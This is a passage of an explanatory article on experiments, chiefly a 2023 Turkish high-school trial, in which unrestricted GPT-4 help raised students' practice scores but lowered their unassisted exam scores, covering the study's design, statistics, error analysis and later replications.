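# Classroom experiments in which chatbot access raised practice scores but lowered exam scores

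## How can better practice scores go with worse exam scores?

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in class. Some used a chat interface built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and others had only their textbooks and notes. Students with the plain chat interface scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which everyone took without help.

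Bastani, Bastani and colleagues first reported these results in July 2024 in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Their experiment, the Turkish trial for short, is one of the studies that can detect a reversal, in which students with access to AI score higher during practice, but lower on a later exam without AI, than students who had no AI. The two results don't contradict each other if, as psychologists have argued for decades, practice scores and exam scores measure different things.

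### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews research on the distinction between the two. It defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour, which let a person remember a skill later and apply it in new situations, and performance as the temporary changes a teacher can observe during practice or just after it. A student who copies a chatbot's worked solution line by line performs well during practice, but nobody can tell whether she has learned anything until she has to work without it.

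Some of the oldest evidence that learning can occur without showing in behaviour comes from a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end of the maze kept making many errors. Another group found food there only from day 11, and its errors then dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start. These rats had been learning the maze before they were fed there.

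Later experiments found the opposite, that good performance can go with poor learning. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to calculate the volume of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one kind of solid before starting the next, and the other group did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems than the second during practice but fewer a week later.

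Studies of guidance are the closest to the chatbot case. In a 1968 experiment, people learned to track a moving target with a joystick, while another person physically guided the movements of half of them. The guided learners did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later, they did worse than the unguided learners and no better than people who had only watched.

In 1992, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation that distinguishes how firmly a memory is tied to the rest of what a person knows (storage strength) from how easily it comes to mind at the moment (retrieval strength). On their account, practice adds less to storage strength when the material is already easy to retrieve, so conditions that make practice feel easy can produce little lasting learning. Robert Bjork later used the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow practice but improve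 retention.

The theory does not imply that help always harms learning. Soderstrom and Bjork add that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. A student who is stuck and has nobody to ask may learn nothing, and a chatbot that helps her continue could teach her something. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether AI help removes useful effort or useless frustration.

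Under Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, a test taken immediately after practice still measures performance. The timing matters because the ranking of two study methods can change within days. In one experiment they describe, people who reread a passage recalled more of it after five minutes than people who had tried to recall it from memory, but less after two days and after a week. The exam in the Turkish trial took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice. It measured what students could do alone, which is much closer to learning than a practice score is, but it could not measure what they would remember a month later.

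### Why early studies of AI could not show learning

Researchers first studied whether chatbots made people more productive, an interest that a review by Microsoft (2025) traces to industry. *Verified, not generated* (2026) summarizes several of the best-known results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support agents raised the productivity of novice agents most. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped less able professional writers more than able ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task outside those abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

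All of these measure output with the tool available. They can show that a writer produces better text with ChatGPT, but not whether she would now write better without it. An employer may not care, since the tool will still be available, but a school has more reason to, because its purpose is to change what students can do. Bastani and colleagues argue that employers should care too, because generative AI makes mistakes and people need the underlying skill to catch them. They compare the problem to autopilot, where the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to fly by hand more often to keep the skill for when the automation fails.

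Classroom research was slow to separate performance from learning. In 2025 Deng and colleagues pooled experiments on ChatGPT in education and estimated that it raised academic performance by 0.7 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. That is a very large effect for education research. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argued that it probably reflects immediate success on the task. The underlying studies give reason to suspect this. Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *The Wrong Test*, relays the meta-analysis's own count of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

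In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) compare a test taken with ChatGPT to an open-book exam, where higher scores are predictable and are weak evidence of what students know. They also found that many of the studies changed other things along with the tool, such as the teaching method or the time students spent on the material, or reported too little for a reader to judge. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) audited a subset of the same experiments and found that only a small minority described the treatment clearly, described what the control group did, and used a valid measure of learning. A second meta-analysis, by Wang and Fan, had estimated an even larger gain of 0.87 standard deviations, but its journal retracted it in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis.

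ChatGPT may still have helped students learn in those experiments. The pooled figure combines two quantities, which can't be separated using that figure alone.

### The practise-then-test design

The experiments that separate performance from learning follow the same plan. All students receive the same teaching, then practise, some with an AI tool (assisted practice) and some without. Finally, everyone takes an unassisted exam, with no AI and usually no notes. The practice scores measure how the tool affects performance, and the exam scores measure what students learned from the session.

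In the Turkish trial, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, students worked through a set of exercises, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. The AI tool was available only during the exercises. Teachers paired each exam problem with a practice problem that tested nearly the same idea, so the exam covered what the students had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to try at each.

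The experiments compare students who used the AI tool with a control group who worked on the same problems for the same lesson, using their books and notes. A lower exam score in the AI group therefore means that those students got less out of the practice period than they would have from ordinary practice. They may still have learned something, and the lower score does not mean that the chatbot erased what they already knew.

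The Turkish trial had two AI groups. One used GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot that gives full answers when a student asks for them. The other used GPT Tutor, which had guardrails, meaning instructions or design features that steer an AI tutor towards giving hints rather than answers.

### Random assignment, one class at a time

Without an experiment, comparing students who already use chatbots with students who do not does not reliably show how chatbots affect exam scores, because the two groups differ in other ways. Struggling students may use chatbots more often, so users would score lower on exams even if the chatbot helped them. Keen students may also be the first to try new tools, which would make chatbots look more helpful than they are.

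Random assignment places students in groups by chance. With enough students, the groups will be similar on average in ability, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In the Turkish trial, for example, the three groups' average marks from the previous year were 0.81, 0.82 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any later gap between the groups then has two possible sources, the tool and luck, and researchers can use statistical tests to estimate how large a gap luck would produce.

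In schools, researchers often assign whole classes to a condition instead of single students, which is called cluster randomization. One reason is that students in the same room talk and look at each other's screens, so a control student sitting beside a chatbot user is not really working without AI. There are also practical reasons, since Bastani and colleagues had 52 laptops, enough for two classes at a time, and had to fit their sessions around the school timetable. OpenAI's *What students gain from ChatGPT critical thinking training* describes a trial at Bocconi University in Italy that also assigned more than a thousand first-year students by class period.

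Cluster randomization has a drawback, because students in one class share a teacher, a time of day and any disruption. If a fire drill interrupts practice, 25 scores may fall together, so they shouldn't be counted as 25 separate pieces of evidence. About fifty classes took part in the Turkish trial, and that number matters more than the thousand students for judging the role of luck, so Bastani and colleagues calculated their margins of error by class. Cluster randomization also works best when the classes are alike from the start. The Turkish school fills its ordinary classes at random but selects students for its honours classes, and the researchers left the honours classes out of their main analysis.

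In five class sessions of the Turkish trial, students assigned to use AI did not get it because the laptops came late, the software failed, or the teacher did not realize that the session was part of the experiment. Bastani and colleagues still counted those students in their AI groups. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares students by their assigned condition, whether or not they received or used it.

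The rule counts some students as chatbot users even though they never saw the chatbot, because moving them to the control group would undo the random assignment. If laptops arrive late more often in disorganized classes, for example, the move would put more disorganized classes in the control group. The rule usually makes an effect look somewhat smaller than it is among students who used the tool. In this case it made little difference, as the estimates hardly changed when the researchers reran the analysis without the five sessions.

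### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Studies report the size of an effect in different units, which can make the same result sound large or small. In an invented example, a control class of five students scores 10, 30, 40, 50 and 70 out of 100 on an exam, for a mean of 40. Another class, which practised with a chatbot, has a mean of 34. The gap is 6 points, or 15% of the control mean.

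The third unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out scores are. The scores here are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30 points from the mean. The squares of these distances average 400, and the SD is the square root of that average, or 20 points. A gap of 6 points is therefore 0.3 SD.

The table keeps the gap at 6 points and changes the control class.

| Control class | Scores | Mean | SD | Gap as % of mean | Gap in SD |
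|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 30, 40, 50, 70 | 40 | 20 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Easier exam | 40, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 70 | 20 | 9% | 0.3 |
| More even class | 25, 35, 40, 45, 55 | 40 | 10 | 15% | 0.6 |

Percentages are easy to understand but depend heavily on how hard the test was. An easier exam raises the control mean, so the same difference in points becomes a smaller percentage, though its size in SDs doesn't change. SDs allow rough comparisons between different tests, so researchers who pool many studies prefer them, but they depend on how varied the students are. Halving the spread of students' scores doubles the difference in SDs without changing the percentage.

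The Turkish exam was hard, and the control group averaged about 32 points out of 100, so the 17% loss was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. The 48% gain in practice scores was 13.7 points, or about 0.5 SD, over a control average of 28.

Even a large gain in practice can fail to raise exam scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 novice programmers, aged 10 to 17, learned Python with or without an AI code generator. The AI group did 1.67 SD better during training. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, it scored 61.3% and the other group scored 62.9%, a difference of 0.05 SD that could easily be due to chance.

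## What did the Turkish high-school trial do and find?

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 818 papers in a Stanford University repository and found only 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Seven of those 20 papers were about high-school students, and one of the seven was a study in Turkey.

The 2024 preprint by Bastani and colleagues describes the Turkish trial's design, its results and the problems students worked on. The *PNAS* version and a revision they posted in April 2026 give the same headline figures.

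### What happened in a session

The trial ran through the autumn semester of 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9, 10 and 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. Ninth-graders worked on logic, sets and divisibility, tenth-graders on combinations, probability and functions, and eleventh-graders on topics including the equations of lines. Özge Kabakcı, a co-author who had chaired the school's mathematics department, led the writing of the problems, which followed the national syllabus.

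After the teacher's review, students had up to 40 minutes to practise on four or five problems. They then had about 30 minutes to solve four exam problems. During practice, students in the AI groups had the same books and notes as the control group, plus a laptop that opened only the chat program. Over the semester, a student in an AI group could use the chatbot for at most 160 minutes.

The result is easier to interpret because all the groups in the Turkish trial had the same time to practise. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* distinguishes between AI's possible effects on how long students study and on how much they learn in a given time. The chatbot could not lower exam scores by letting students leave practice early, though a student who got her answers quickly could still spend the remaining minutes idle.

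The exam problems closely followed the practice problems. One tenth-grade practice problem asked how many groups of five one can choose from six girls and five boys if each group needs at least one boy. The quick method is to count all groups of five, which is 462, and subtract the 6 that contain only girls, leaving 456. The matching exam problem asked how many four-person medical crews one can choose from four doctors and five nurses if each crew needs at least one nurse. The same method gives 126 minus 1, or 125. To reuse the method on the exam half an hour later, a student had to have understood the subtraction, not just written down 456.

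Some practice problems matched their exam counterparts less closely. The last practice problem in that session relied on the fact that a class has as many possible groups of 5 as groups of 11 only if it has 16 students. The last exam problem asked how many ways there are to pair chess players from three schools. But most of the exam tested whether students could reuse a method they had just seen. A chatbot's worked solution ought to help on such a test if the student studies it, so lower scores are more surprising than they would be on an exam about something new.

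Practice scores counted towards grades, so students earned marks for correct practice answers however they got them. Students may have less reason to copy when practice is ungraded.

Bastani and colleagues hired master's and doctoral students in engineering and mathematics from two Turkish universities to mark the papers instead of the teachers, who might be more generous to students they expected to do well. The graders marked blind, using a rubric the teachers had designed. Each grader marked whole classes, so a strict grader could lower an entire class's scores, and the researchers adjusted their results for this.

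### Who was in each group

Each class stayed in the same group for all four sessions. The researchers assigned classes to groups using an integer program, which finds the best set of yes-or-no choices under given constraints. A simple lottery could have put three AI classes in the same time slot, when there were laptops for only two. The program fitted the classes to the timetable, kept the groups similar in size and matched them on observable characteristics. The comparison also relies partly on the school's practice of filling its ordinary classes at random.

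The main analysis covers 839 students, with 320 in the control group, 242 using GPT Base and 277 using GPT Tutor. It excludes the honours classes and students who did not complete a background survey. Each student has one practice score and one exam score for every session attended, which gives 2,848 of each.

Bastani and colleagues compared the groups on 13 characteristics, from previous marks to household size. Only visits to a training centre outside school differed significantly at the usual 5% level. One such difference among 13 is unsurprising, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

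About 62% of these students had a private tutor, and 77% had two parents with college degrees. A trial in one school can't show whether a chatbot would affect students differently if they had nobody else to ask. Dolan (2026) also notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that the trial covered only mathematics and took place when chatbots were still a novelty.

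### How the researchers estimated the effects

The simplest way to measure the effects would be to subtract the control group's average score from the average in each AI group. For their main results, Bastani and colleagues instead used a regression, a calculation that compares groups while holding other differences constant. They ran it once for practice scores and once for exam scores:

score = β₁·Base + β₂·Tutor + β₃·GPA + θ + δ + α + λ + ε

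The score is one student's mark in one session, on a scale from 0 to 1. Base equals 1 for students in GPT Base classes and 0 for everyone else, and Tutor does the same for GPT Tutor classes. GPA is the student's average mark from the previous year. Four fixed effects adjust for the session (θ), grader (δ), grade level (α) and teacher (λ). The final term, ε, is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep.

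The estimate of β₁ is the average gap between GPT Base students and control students with the same previous marks, session, grade level, teacher and grader. The estimate of β₂ is the corresponding gap for GPT Tutor students.

Random assignment should already make the groups similar, so the adjustments mainly make the estimates more precise. Previous marks are especially useful for this. Students whose previous average was 10 points higher out of 100 scored about 13 points higher on the exam, and adjusting for this removes much of the variation that would otherwise obscure the chatbot's effect. The other adjustments correct for chance differences between the groups, such as GPT Base classes happening to get the strictest grader.

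### Practice scores rose and exam scores fell

The control group averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 on the exam. The table shows how far each AI group's scores differed from these averages after the adjustments. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial many times.

| Comparison with the control group | Difference in score | Standard error | % of control mean | Difference in SD |
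|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, practice | +0.137 | 0.031 | +48% | +0.48 |
| GPT Tutor, practice | +0.361 | 0.032 | +127% | +1.26 |
| GPT Base, exam | −0.054 | 0.022 | −17% | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor, exam | −0.004 | 0.013 | −1% | −0.01 |

The 127% for GPT Tutor, for example, is 0.361 divided by the control average of 0.284. The last column uses the standard deviation of the control group's scores, which was 0.287 in practice and 0.277 on the exam.

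GPT Tutor students scored highest in practice, followed by GPT Base students and then the control group. On the exam, the control group and the GPT Tutor group scored nearly the same, and the GPT Base group scored lower than both. GPT Base therefore raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, while GPT Tutor raised practice scores much more without measurably improving exam scores.

Each exam had four problems. The average control student earned the equivalent of 1.28 correct answers per exam, and the average GPT Base student earned about 1.07 after the adjustments. Over all four exams, the loss adds up to a little less than one problem out of 16.

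In the regression, the loss of 5.4 points out of 100 is the same size as the exam gap between two students whose averages in the previous year differed by about 4 points. That is a modest difference in ability, but the loss arose from sessions with at most 40 minutes of practice each, on problems chosen to prepare students for the exam.

### How large could the exam loss be?

The 17% estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side, runs from a loss of 0.011 to a loss of 0.097, or roughly 3% to 30% of the control average. The trial gives fairly good evidence that GPT Base lowered exam scores, but the loss could be anywhere from trivial to very serious.

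The interval for GPT Tutor runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 7%. Any average effect on these exams was probably within that range, but the trial did not show that GPT Tutor had no effect on learning.

Donohue and Christensen (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning: A Simulated Randomized Control Trial*, provide an outside check on the trial's calculations. Most of their project uses scores they simulated from the published estimates, so its agreement with the trial is not evidence about chatbots. In a March 2026 update, however, they reran the main regression on the original researchers' released data and obtained the same estimates. Matching the estimates rules out a simple error in the reported regression, but does not test whether the result would recur with other students. They calculated a p-value of 0.020 for the exam loss, which means that if GPT Base had no effect,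 chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time.

Donohue and Christensen also asked whether the trial was large enough to detect the loss, which depends on how alike the scores within a class are. They calculated that if 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, a trial of this size would have at least a four-in-five chance of detecting an exam effect only if the effect was 0.088 or more. The researchers found an effect of 0.054.

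That calculation is too pessimistic because it ignores the precision gained from previous marks and from testing each student several times. The regression's standard error reflects both. By a common rule, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.062 here, which is still slightly larger than the observed loss. When a trial is only just large enough to detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too big, because smaller ones would not have been significant. The true loss may therefore be somewhat below 17%.

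### The preregistered test gives a smaller loss

Bastani and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report the one with the most striking result. They planned to compare the average scores of each pair of groups with t-tests, which don't adjust for previous marks, teachers or graders. The 17% figure comes from the regression instead. In the planned t-test, GPT Base students scored 0.035 below the control group on the exam, or about 11% lower.

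The two estimates probably differ because of the adjustments for session, grader, grade level and teacher. Previous marks can't explain the difference, because the GPT Base and control groups had almost identical averages the year before. Without the adjustments, the practice gain from GPT Base is also higher, at 0.19 instead of 0.137. Both changes could arise if GPT Base classes happened to have more generous graders or easier problems, which would have raised their scores throughout the session.

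If that is what happened, the regression should correct for it, and 17% is the better estimate. But the correction depends on separating graders' strictness from the chatbot's effect, even though each grader marked only some of the classes. Readers who distrust that step have reason to put more weight on the 11%.

The planned test also looks more precise than it is. Its 95% interval for the exam loss, 0.012 to 0.057, is about as narrow as one would expect if all the scores were independent, but scores from the same class are not. With the standard error from the regression, which allows for shared classes, the interval around the estimated loss of 0.035 would run from a loss of 0.078 to a gain of 0.008. The planned test supports the direction of the result but would not rule out chance by itself.

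The plan also included a direct comparison of the two AI groups. GPT Tutor students scored 0.028 higher on the exam than GPT Base students (p = 0.019), though the same doubt about precision applies.

The researchers probably didn't choose the regression in the hope of finding harm. Alp Sungu, one of the lead authors, told Dolan that he had not expected AI to hurt learning. There are also good reasons to use the regression, since it accounts for both the classes and the graders. Still, the most quoted number from the trial is larger than the one its preregistered analysis produced.

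### Changing who and what the analysis includes

Bastani and colleagues repeated the analysis with different samples and adjustments. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the main control average so the rows are comparable.

| Analysis | GPT Base, exam | As % of main control mean | GPT Tutor, exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | −0.054 | −17% | −0.004 |
| Preregistered t-test | −0.035 | −11% | −0.006 |
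| With the honours classes | −0.064 | −20% | +0.001 |
| With students who did not complete the survey | −0.069 | −21% | +0.001 |
| With survey answers as extra adjustments | −0.041 | −13% | −0.001 |
| Without the class sessions that missed their treatment | −0.054 | −17% | −0.004 |

In every version of the analysis, GPT Base students did worse than the control group, and GPT Tutor students scored close to it. The researchers also ran the regression on individual problems instead of whole exams and got the same estimate of −0.054. The largest estimate of the GPT Base group's loss was about twice the smallest.

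The rows that involve the survey need some care because a student's group could have affected whether she completed it. The researchers sent the survey out at the start of the semester, but students filled it in over the following months, some after the sessions had begun. If students who enjoyed using the laptops were more willing to answer, for example, excluding non-respondents could make the groups less alike. When the researchers put those students back, the loss grew to 0.069, so their absence from the main sample does not explain the loss.

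Adjusting for the survey answers reduced the loss to 0.041, which is only just significant at the usual threshold. Some of this adjustment is useful, because about 66% of GPT Base students had a private tutor, compared with 57% of the control group. But the answers also include earlier use of ChatGPT, and students who had already used GPT-4 in class might report more experience with chatbots than they had before the experiment. Donohue and Christensen found that GPT Base students did report more ChatGPT use than the control group. If the experiment changed those answers, adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

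Bastani and colleagues had planned to check whether students with more chatbot experience responded differently, but dropped the comparison because of this timing problem. Donohue and Christensen later ran it on the released data. The exam loss was almost the same for students who reported having used ChatGPT before and those who did not. Because it is unclear when students answered, this is only weak evidence that experience made no difference.

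### Missed treatments and absent students

Five class sessions went ahead without their AI tool, but only three of them were in the main sample. Those three were all GPT Base sessions and had only 43 student scores in total, which helps explain why excluding them made so little difference.

Absences are a more general threat, because students choose whether to come to school. On average, 12.3% of students missed each session. If weaker students had avoided ordinary practice but turned up when they could use a chatbot, the GPT Base classes would have had more weak students on exam day, and so a lower average score, even if the chatbot did no harm.

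Attendance was about 2.5 percentage points lower with GPT Base than in the control group and 0.3 points higher with GPT Tutor. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Students with higher marks the previous year were slightly more likely to attend, and the regression adjusts for those marks.

### Did weaker and stronger students respond differently?

Bastani and colleagues had planned to check whether the loss in exam scores varied with students' previous marks, private tutoring and hours of study.

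During practice, GPT Base raised scores by about 18 points out of 100 for students whose previous marks were below the median, compared with 10 points for those above it. Students with private tutors gained about 16 points, compared with 9 for those without. Tutored students may have been better at using help, but the trial's data can't be used to test that explanation.

GPT Base lowered exam scores by an estimated 4.2 points for students with lower previous marks and 6.8 for those with higher marks. The estimated loss was 6.5 points for students without a private tutor and 4.8 for those with one. It was 6.8 points for students who studied less at home and 4.0 for those who studied more. Chance could easily explain all three differences between groups.

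The chatbot could have been much worse for the weaker half of the class than for the stronger half, or the reverse, without the trial detecting it. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups was nearly 5 points either way, almost as large as the average loss.

The one possible exception was in the GPT Tutor group, where students who studied more at home scored about 2 points above comparable control students on the exam, while those who studied less scored about 2.5 points below. The difference passes only a lenient statistical threshold, which chance alone would cross in about one comparison out of ten. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, counting both AI groups and both scores, so they should have expected about one result like this even if study habits made no difference.

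### The gap between students narrowed only in practice

Several early workplace studies found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. To see whether the same happened in class, Bastani and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. For each class, they squared each student's share of the class's total points and added up the squares. The index is low when students earn similar scores and high when a few students earn most of the points.

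GPT Base lowered the index by 0.043 during practice and GPT Tutor lowered it by 0.077, which suggests that scores became more equal. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the index, however. If a chatbot added 20 points to every student's score, the index would drop even though the gaps between students stayed the same. Average practice scores rose a great deal in both AI groups, so the index would probably have fallen somewhat even if weaker students had not caught up at all.

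The results by previous marks are better evidence that GPT Base narrowed the gap during practice, since weaker students gained nearly 8 points more than stronger ones. On the exam, the index did not change significantly with either chatbot. With GPT Base, both weaker and stronger students had lower estimated exam scores than comparable students who had practised without AI.

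## Why did students with the unrestricted chatbot do worse?

Bastani and colleagues considered two ways GPT Base could have lowered exam scores. Its mistakes could have taught students wrong methods, which they then repeated on the exam. Or students could have copied its answers without doing the thinking that makes practice useful, which the researchers call using it as a "crutch".

The cause matters when choosing a chatbot for a classroom. A more accurate model would prevent a loss caused by the chatbot's errors, but it might worsen a loss caused by students copying its answers, because copying would earn them more marks.

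GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. The researchers gave it the correct solution to each problem, so it rarely made mistakes, and they instructed it not to give students the answer. Either change could explain why its users' exam scores didn't drop, so comparing the two chatbots can't show whether GPT Base's users did worse because of its mistakes or because it gave them answers. Simple distraction by the laptops is an unlikely explanation, since GPT Tutor's users had laptops too.

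GPT Base's instructions did little to discourage copying. They described it as a tutor that should help the student through the problem, but added that it should "follow the student's instructions carefully". A student who asked for an answer therefore usually got one.

### How often GPT Base was wrong

To measure the error rate, the researchers asked "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. This was the message students sent most often, and it made up 31% of opening messages to GPT Base. The researchers started a new conversation each time because GPT-4 could answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They then classified the answers by hand.

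GPT Base was right 51% of the time. It made a logical error, meaning that some or all of its steps were wrong, 42% of the time. Another 8% of its answers contained an arithmetic error, in which the method was right but a calculation was not. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The problem about choosing five people from six girls and five boys, with at least one boy, illustrates the difference between logical and arithmetic errors. A chatbot might pick one of the five boys, then any four of the remaining ten people, and multiply 5 by 210 to get 1,050, which is a logical error because it counts many groups more than once. A chatbot that correctly subtracted the 6 all-girl groups from the 462 possible groups, but wrote 466 instead of 456, would have made an arithmetic error.

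With these error rates, a student who copied one chatbot answer for each problem would have got about half of them right. GPT Base students averaged about 42 points out of 100 in practice, compared with 28 for the control group. The chatbot alone would probably have scored higher than the average student who used it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students either could not detect its mistakes or did not want to make the effort to check.

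### Did the errors carry over to the exam?

GPT Base made far more errors on some practice problems than on others, and each exam problem had a practice counterpart, so the researchers could test whether the errors misled students. If they did, GPT Base students should have lost the most on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base tended to solve by a wrong method. For example, a student who had learned from GPT Base to multiply 5 by 210 would make the same kind of mistake half an hour later on the exam problem about doctors and nurses.

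The researchers added GPT-4's error rates to their regression on individual problems, which covers 13,484 practice results and 11,392 exam results. They included the error rates on their own, in case the problems that GPT-4 got wrong were also harder for students. They also multiplied the error rates by an indicator for each AI group, to see whether the chatbot's effect changed as the error rate rose.

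The estimates for GPT Base can be written as two equations. L is the share of GPT Base's answers with a logical error, A is the share with an arithmetic error, and each effect is the difference from the control group on a scale from 0 to 1.

practice effect = 0.362 − 0.448 × L − 0.492 × A

exam effect = −0.035 − 0.029 × L − 0.099 × A

At the average error rates (L = 0.42 and A = 0.08), the practice effect is 0.362 − 0.188 − 0.039, or 0.134, and the exam effect is −0.035 − 0.012 − 0.008, or −0.055. Both are very close to the trial's main results. The table compares this case with two extremes.

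| GPT Base's answers to the practice problem | Practice effect | Exam effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | +0.362 | −0.035 |
| Average error rates | +0.134 | −0.055 |
| Always a logical error | −0.086 | −0.064 |

The chatbot's errors greatly affected practice scores. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those using a chatbot that was always right would have scored an estimated 36 points higher out of 100, while those using one that always used a wrong method would have scored about 9 points lower. The difference on the exam was much smaller, with an estimated loss of 3.5 points for the first chatbot and 6.4 for the second, and chance could easily explain it.

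Copying would produce this pattern. A student who copies a wrong answer without reading the solution loses practice marks but doesn't learn the wrong method, so it can't mislead her later. She also learns nothing from a right answer copied this way.

Bastani and colleagues also argue that high-school students know arithmetic well, so those who read the chatbot's solutions should have caught more of its arithmetic errors than its logical ones. Yet both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts (0.448 and 0.492), which suggests that students were not reading closely.

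Both arguments rest on imprecise estimates. The standard error for logical errors in the exam equation is 0.040. At the average error rate, logical errors could have lowered exam scores by anywhere from zero to 4.5 points, and 4.5 points would be most of the total loss. The estimate for arithmetic errors during practice is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.72, so students may have caught a fair number of them.

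The results for GPT Tutor also show a problem with using GPT Base's error rates to explain scores. GPT Tutor students never saw GPT Base's answers, so GPT Base's mistakes could not have affected them. But GPT Tutor raised scores significantly more on problems where GPT Base made more arithmetic errors, both in practice and on the exam. The error rates therefore seem to reflect other features of the problems, such as long calculations, and those features may also explain some of the apparent effect of errors on GPT Base students.

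The result for logical errors during practice holds up under this check, because the corresponding estimate for GPT Tutor is close to zero. On the exam, however, GPT Base's logical errors predict slightly worse results for GPT Tutor students than for GPT Base students, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors themselves lowered exam scores.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to newer, more accurate models. Its exam effect of −0.035 has a standard error of 0.027, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 1.8. If the estimate is right, nearly two-thirds of the loss would remain even with a perfect chatbot, but because the interval includes zero, the trial alone does not prove that an accurate chatbot does any harm.

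### What students typed

The chat logs are more direct evidence of how students used GPT Base. The researchers analysed only each student's first message on each problem, so that students who wrote a lot would not dominate the results. They used software to group messages with similar meanings and labelled the groups by hand. The table shows the three most common types of message in each session.

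| Session | Pasted the question | Asked for the answer | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 24% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 26% | 36% | 9% |

Bastani and colleagues call the first two types superficial. These made up about two-thirds of first messages in the first two sessions, just under half in the third and 62% in the fourth. Students didn't need to paste the question because GPT Base already had it. Even the "asked for help" group includes messages such as "can u solve this question", which is hard to distinguish from asking for the answer.

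GPT Base students' messages did not become lastingly more thoughtful over the semester, whereas GPT Tutor users increasingly asked for help or offered their own answers. Only a small fraction of GPT Base students' sessions contained no superficial messages. This is a strict standard, because a student who worked hard on every problem and then asked for one answer would fail it.

The logs don't record what students did on paper. In a session with up to 40 minutes of practice, a GPT Base student's first and last messages were 15.5 minutes apart on average. Some students may have spent the rest of the time attempting the problems before messaging the chatbot, and others may have finished early and talked to their friends. A student who asked for the answer could also have been checking her own work.

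Alp Sungu told Dolan that students tend to use standard AI tools as an "answer machine". The messages fit that description, but the researchers inferred copying from messages and scores. They did not compare each student's written work with the chatbot's replies. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides similar indirect evidence from outside the trial. It found that after ChatGPT's release, US college students spent less and less time on word problems they could paste into a chatbot, except when supervised.

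### Experiments with an accurate chatbot

An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving people a chatbot that doesn't make mistakes. If their unassisted scores still fall, errors can't be the reason. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

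In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to ones with several steps. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in a panel beside the problems. They had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. After 12 problems the panel disappeared, and both groups did the last three without help.

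Participants could skip any problem. The researchers paid them the same amount however many they solved and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up, although a person may also skip a problem because they don't know how to solve it.

People who used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group, a difference of 0.45 SD. They also skipped nearly twice as many. However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, which made the chatbot look more harmful than it was.

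Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers excluded people who got all three of its easy problems wrong. This time the exclusion rates were similar, at about 12% and 13%. The control group also had a side panel, which showed worked examples from the pretest and disappeared at the same point as GPT-5, so any disruption from losing the panel would affect both groups.

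The difference in unassisted scores fell by more than half, to 0.20 SD, but remained statistically significant. The table gives the results for the final three problems in all three experiments, after exclusions.

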